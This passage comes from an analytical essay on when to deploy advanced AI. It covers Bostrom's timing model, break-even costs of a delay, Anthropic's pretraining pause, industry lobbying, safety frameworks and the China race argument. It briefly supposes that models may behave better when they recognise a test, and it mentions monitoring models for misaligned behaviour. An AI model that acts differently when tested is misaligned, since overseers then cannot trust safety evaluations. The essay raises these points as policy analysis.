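where *p* is the chance of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which research lowers it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. These are the waits for some combinations:

| Chance of catastrophe today | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
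|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The wait is longest when progress is moderate, because very slow progress is not worth waiting for and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. People who follow the rule also accept a lot of danger. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, they will stop waiting when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19 per cent.

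However, the formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths a year, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year. The actual rate is lower because most people alive today are decades away from dying. At that rate, the best wait for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year is roughly ten years, not eight months.

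His case for short delays therefore depends heavily on when safety improves. He expects the fastest progress in the first months after developers build a system capable enough to deploy, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help with their work. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is that developers should move quickly until they have such a system, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. He would have them launch earlier if the system keeps passing tests and later if it keeps failing. This is plausible, but developers would learn less from the pause if models behave better when they recognise a test.

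The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing, and in *full speed ahead* he calls such accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances. That reading fits the first half of Bostrom's advice better than the second. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a reader feared that people would quote it in support of acceleration, although its calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he had considered only the interests of people alive today, and that this was not the view he would endorse all things considered. He had planned a second analysis, of how to minimise the risk of extinction, but set it aside because of length, according to his note at the top of the post.

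### A break-even calculation

An invented example shows how much it matters to leave out future generations. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by one year costs the world $4 trillion in lost benefits, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. By Jones's figures, the life of a 40-year-old American is worth about $10 million, but most people are much poorer, so this example uses an average of $1 million. A catastrophe would cost $8,000 trillion. The delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4/8,000, or 0.05 percentage points. A delay that lowered the chance from 5 per cent to 4.9 per cent would be worth twice its cost.

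If AI would also have prevented half of the year's 62 million deaths, the delay costs another $31 trillion, and the reduction has to be about nine times as large to justify the delay.

A year's delay costs future generations little, whereas extinction costs them everything. Anyone who cares about them should therefore count the loss from extinction as larger:

| Weight on future generations, relative to everyone alive | Break-even reduction if the delay costs only $4 trillion | If it also costs 31 million lives |
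|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 230 |
| Equal | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 9 times as much | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 99 times as much | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 23,000 |

Nobody could measure a reduction of 1 in 200,000. For people who give future generations that much weight, the growth lost to a delay hardly matters, and the argument is about whether the delay makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could make things worse, such as pushing work into secret military programmes or to less careful countries. Chips and methods could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced abruptly once it ended.

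Other dangers also limit how long it makes sense to wait. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), waiting another year is worthwhile if safety research reduces the risk from AI by more than the chance that something else destroys humanity in that year. If nuclear war and other dangers that a safe superintelligence could prevent add up to 0.1 per cent a year, every entry in the table rises by about 1 in 1,000. For someone who values the future so highly that only humanity's survival matters, a 20 per cent risk that halves every year justifies a wait of about seven years, compared with 2.6 under Bostrom's formula. If the risk falls by only a tenth each year, the wait is 29 years. Even so, Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent.

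One of Jones's results is an argument against a permanent ban on AI but has little bearing on a delay, because he compares AI now with no AI ever. When he gives the future more weight and assumes that AI brings infinite wealth and halves the death rate, the acceptable chance of extinction rises above 90 per cent, because future generations would live longer too. Waiting five years would leave nearly all of those longer lives intact.

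### Whether anyone uses the time

Delaying a model's release by a year loses a year of benefits and leaves the risk unchanged if the safeguards are the same and nobody has learned anything in the meantime. A delay can be useful even if it doesn't postpone any danger, provided the developer uses the time well. Anthropic's latest delay may be an example.

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons. The company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (its internal numbers) from theft and to better align the model with its makers' intentions. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei considered six weeks a very substantial delay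 because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on the post adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of its training run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic has not stopped its research, so it can presumably use six more weeks of improvements when the training run starts.

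A shorter wait can cause a longer delay if it slows the research itself. As an experiment, Anthropic will not use a new frontier model to make later models more capable until 14 days after training it. Lifland expects that if the company kept this up while AI took over more and more AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait has a larger effect than the postponement because it applies to each new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would gain only about four months, since researchers could carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The paper also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its results do not independently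 confirm the project's forecasts.

Some critics think this is far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an international agreement.

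The postponement may still have been worthwhile. If AI is worth $4 trillion a year, as in the example, a delay of two and a half days costs the world about $27 billion, and reducing the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 290,000 would justify it. Better protection against theft could plausibly achieve that, although outsiders can't yet tell how much Anthropic's has improved. Customers may also wait six weeks longer for the next model, but they can use a rival's in the meantime.

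Bostrom finds a delay relatively attractive when a leading company gives up part of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a delay needs no new regulator, and it is less likely than a government ban to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. That also means it cannot last long, since he estimates that the current leader is a few months ahead.

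## What AI companies have argued and done

AI companies disagree about precaution, and some have changed their position more than once. At different times, their leaders have asked for something close to the strong version of the principle, called it disastrous, and voluntarily adopted parts of it.

### From licences to "disastrous" and back

In July 2017 Elon Musk, then a backer of OpenAI, told American governors that regulators should say to AI developers, "make sure this is safe and then you can go—otherwise, slow down." A columnist replied in Reason's *Elon Musk Is Wrong about Artificial Intelligence and the Precautionary Principle* that Musk was, perhaps unknowingly, recommending the precautionary principle, which the article sums up as "Never do anything for the first time." That summary fits the super-strong version of the principle better than it fits Musk's proposal, which let developers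 go ahead after showing that their work was safe.

The best-known attack on the principle from the technology business is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023 by Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm funds AI companies. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his list of enemies, which includes the precautionary principle, sustainability and risk management. He also wrote that the principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, according to excerpts on the website AI for Less Suffering, but the principle's origins in environmental law don't support this.

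Andreessen's better argument is that slowing AI down will kill people whom AI could have saved, which he calls "a form of murder", as 404 Media reported. Bostrom makes a more careful version of this argument. But by the same reasoning, releasing a model that kills people is also murder, so the comparison again depends on how likely each outcome is. Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors capture only about 2 per cent of the value their technology creates. If that holds for AI, developers' lost profits are far smaller than what the public loses from a delay. However, developers also bear only part of the harm they cause, so the estimate is no reason to trust their judgment about when to release a model.

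Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued both for and against licensing. At a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2023 (*Senate Hearing 118-037*), he agreed that the government should license AI tools like his and that an agency should be able to take a licence away. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, saw no need for a new agency but thought some tools would "potentially" need a licence.

Two years later Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". Microsoft's president and the head of the chipmaker AMD agreed. The question was loaded, since few people would defend a heavy-handed process. According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, Altman was mostly worried about rules on training data and about America's ability to build data centres and make chips. These concerns don't show that testing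 a finished model before release would be harmful. Altman also told another senator that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of it going too far.

By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for mandatory rules again. Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, sets out the company's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wants developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place", which would put part of the burden of proof on them. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's requests include compulsory alignment tests before deployment. But Lehane does not propose that a regulator could refuse a release, so his proposal is still some way from the licence that Altman accepted in 2023.

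Anthropic's chief executive went further in June. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that outside experts test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. As under American drug law before 1962, a release could go ahead unless the government objected.

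Amodei also explains why Anthropic had asked only for disclosure. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and he feared that an early law would impose pointless duties while missing the real risks. Disclosure would produce evidence for a better law later, but lawmakers would have to act on it, and Amodei worries that they are at least a year behind.

### Letters, lobbying and election money

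OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. In an August 2024 letter, OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, and that such rules should be set at the federal level. Senator Wiener replied that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving the state, because it covered anyone doing business in California. Meta was particularly concerned about developers who release open models.

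Anthropic at first asked for amendments to the bill. It wanted the state to do much less precautionary enforcement before any harm had occurred, and instead to hold companies liable when their carelessness led to a catastrophe. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, called it a tough decision but said California should probably pass the bill.

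The companies split differently over the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, claiming that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, asked the EU to pause the Act's main duties for two years. Most of these companies use AI rather than develop frontier models. The French developer Mistral was an exception, and it signed both the request and the code. The EU later postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models.

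American companies have put most of their effort into federal pre-emption, a national law that overrides state laws. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules in March 2025. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI rules that summer, Amodei publicly opposed it as too blunt. A later bill would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours.

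With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI began lobbying state by state for similar laws that Congress could later adopt nationally, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. In September it also backed parts of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had never before supported a federal requirement for outside audits. Anthropic drafted its own bill and faced criticism in October after a copy leaked, according to Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*.

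The companies and their leaders have also funded election campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI rules. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules, reported raising $125 million in 2025, with Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its main backers. Meta had put about $65 million into its own political groups by February 2026. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. On these early figures, the side that wants lighter rules had over nine times as much money, but the figures exclude other donors and the rest of the campaign period.

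The spending sometimes conflicts with the statements. Lehane lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws that OpenAI has supported, but Leading the Future chose the Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Brockman gives to the fund as an individual, and OpenAI is not responsible for its choices. Even so, a legislator considering sponsoring a similar law will probably give the advertisements more weight than the endorsement.

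### Promises to stop

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks like those that California now requires. A typical framework describes a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards needed for a model that has it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer is supposed to hold the model back.

Companies have used these policies in a precautionary way. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make such a weapon. It called the step precautionary and provisional, much as the European Commission had recommended in 2000. Two months later OpenAI did the same for an agent, although it had no definite evidence that the agent would help a novice cause severe harm. Both developers treated missing evidence as a reason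 for protection, but each applied its own threshold, the practice that Singhal criticises.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 safety frameworks from AI companies against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have avoided much of the weakness without any advance in the science.

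The weakest parts include the ones that matter most for precaution. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody has yet identified, and none reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many wrote only that they "may consider" pausing, often without naming who would decide. Several measure their risk against what competitors are already doing, and if every developer did so, a single reckless company could set the standard for all of them.

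The scores have limits because Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped design the scoring criteria, and because they graded what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. A company with a vague policy can still work carefully. But the prospect of a fine in California for breaking promises gives companies' lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

Anthropic made one of the clearest promises to stop. In 2023 it committed to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would delay a model if it both led the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while rivals raced ahead. His argument has some force, because customers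 would move to another company. But the promise was meant for situations in which stopping would mean losing ground to competitors, and the new policy allows Anthropic to continue when it is behind a competitor, even if it thinks the danger is serious.

Two months later Anthropic showed more restraint than its policy might suggest. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software first. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but was unsure how much the model helped in finding them. In June, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues had proposed this kind of staged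 release.

OpenAI let the government review its Astra model before release, although the process is voluntary. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) quotes Altman: "But we of course did it." A developer has little reason to refuse a review that cannot stop a release. The arrangement will be tested when officials object to a model the company wants to sell.

### "China will win"

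Companies most often argue that strict rules would let China take the lead in AI. At the 2025 hearing, Altman described American models as the best in the world but thought they were ahead by "not a huge amount of time". He asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The argument holds only if a rule would slow American developers enough to lose their lead, Chinese developers would not slow down too, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger the rule would prevent.

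Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym, estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He has an interest in the answer, but Epoch AI reached a similar figure in early 2026, calculating that Chinese models had trailed by about seven months on average since 2023. The gap in computing power looks much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but it is consistent with Huawei making far fewer chips than Nvidia.

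How much of the lead a rule uses up depends on what it slows. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and Chinese developers keep progressing at the present American pace:

| Effect of the rule in America | Time until the lead is gone |
|---|---|
| Every release comes a month later, but research continues | Never; the lead in released models falls to eight months |
| Progress is 10 per cent slower | 7.5 years |
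| Progress is 25 per cent slower | 3 years |
| Progress is 50 per cent slower | 18 months |
| Progress stops | 9 months |

The delays from a month of tests before each release do not accumulate from one model to the next, because the developer can work on the next model during the tests. The China argument is therefore a weak objection to testing but a strong objection to a long halt in one country. The table may overstate the danger of a slowdown, since Chinese developers learn partly from American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The table may also understate the danger, because a lead of a few months could become much more valuable if AI soon does most AI research.

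Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering most chatbots to the public. Under a 2024 technical standard, they prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and reviewers who sample the answers must find at least 90 per cent of them acceptable. China therefore has a form of the pre-release approval that Altman called disastrous for America, yet its developers have stayed within about a year of the frontier. The comparison is imperfect because the assessments mainly concern political and illegal content and do not cover models that a company uses only internally. They show that a country can require approval and remain competitive, but not that Chinese companies are taking precautions against catastrophe.

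Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger depends on what the danger is. If a government might use AI for surveillance or war, who is ahead matters a great deal. If developers cannot control a very capable system, where it was built does little to protect people. Brad Smith of Microsoft defined the race differently at the 2025 hearing, as a contest over whose technology the rest of the world adopts. By that measure, delays can hurt even a country with better models, because early suppliers are hard to replace. But Lehane argues that countries will adopt only AI they trust, which makes strong safeguards part of the competition.

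Companies also use the argument about less careful rivals at home, where it points the other way. If Anthropic slows down alone, OpenAI or xAI may overtake it. A national law would bind all three, so the fear of domestic rivals is a reason to have one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position in terms of a standard problem in game theory. Suppose each of two developers values the outcomes like this, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst:

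| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Developer races | 4 | 2 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed down together. The same reasoning applies to two countries, except that no government can enforce a rule on both. They would need an agreement that lets each check whether the other is complying.

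Anyone who sincerely fears China should support joint limits, and several company leaders have accepted this. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that there had to be controls with "global effect". Lehane wants countries to take compatible approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. A week earlier, in a passage Lifland quotes, he had called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable.

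A company that makes a conditional promise of this kind gives up nothing until somebody meets the condition. Working to bring an agreement about, such as by funding research on how to verify one, is better evidence of sincerity. Inspectors could look for large data centres and count chips, but would find it much harder to detect better training methods. Lifland would have America pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would have America resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. This is risky, because the pause would use up part of a short lead before anyone knew whether China would agree. China may at least be willing to talk. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration planned to host President Xi Jinping for a September summit on AI risk and safety.

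### How far to discount what companies say

Everyone in this debate has interests. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, told ministers in September 2026 that the worst outcome was to be "left behind" by AI. Andreessen's firm profits if the companies it funds grow quickly. The interests of developers who ask for regulation are less obvious. Critics quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* suspect established companies of wanting rules that keep competitors out. Warning about a product's dangers can also advertise it by implying that it is powerful. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before it called for the option of a pause in June. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told Scientific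 American that he did not think the call was genuine.

A company's interest in how AI is regulated is a good reason to discount its claims about what compliance would cost or how safe its unreleased model is. Outsiders mostly have to take its word on these points, so they should ask for independent evidence. That interest is a poor reason to reject the argument about China, which outsiders can check for themselves and which would have the same weak points whoever made it.

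A company's statements deserve more weight when they go against its interest. Amodei's proposal would let the government block Anthropic's own products, which could be very expensive for the company. Some proposals also don't fit the suspicion that AI companies want regulation to keep competitors out. Lehane wants frontier rules to cover only a handful of rich laboratories and exempt start-ups, although a start-up that caught up would then face them. Actions that lose a company money are even better evidence. Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted Mythos Preview, although withdrawing its promise to pause protected its sales.

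OpenAI now supports bills it had not endorsed before. Lehane attributes the change to a jump in its models' abilities, while Politico attributes it to the industry's failing push for a favorable federal law. Both may be right, and the attack on Hugging Face in July probably mattered too. If politics explains part of the change, it could be reversed under a different Congress, which is a reason to put commitments into law while companies still support them.

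### Staff and the public

Employees have often wanted more precaution than their employers. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former staff of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. In July 2026, over 1,100 people at the leading companies, including some chief executives, asked the US government to help prepare a way to slow AI down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives a slightly later count. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, answered the request with "They could just stop." That is a fair challenge to the chief executives, but the researchers who signed cannot stop their companies, and a company that stopped alone would face the problem in the table above. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, concluded that "we must coordinate to slow down the race."

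Some former employees have been harsher. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Former employees know things that outsiders do not, and they have given up a salary to speak freely. But people who think the risk is tolerable tend to stay, and those who stay often own shares, so neither group is a neutral sample of expert opinion.

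The AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October 2026, found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. Public opinion is relevant to how much risk a society should accept, which the European Commission treated as a political question, but it doesn't show how dangerous AI is, because most people have no special knowledge of that.

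In May 2024, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen asked 1,330 American adults directly about the two principles for *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025). People who agreed more strongly with the precautionary statement worried more about AI but were only slightly less willing to support its development. With other answers held constant, support was about 0.4 points lower on a seven-point scale among people who completely agreed with that statement than among those who completely disagreed. For the statement about innovation, support was about 2.3 points higher among those who completely agreed.

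The wording makes these results hard to apply to a particular law. The precautionary statement was that scientists should understand "all of the problems that might arise" before releasing more AI applications, which is close to the super-strong version. The innovation statement was that Silicon Valley should have freedom "while thinking and planning intelligently for any collateral effects". A person could easily agree with the innovation statement and still want developers to test their models before release.
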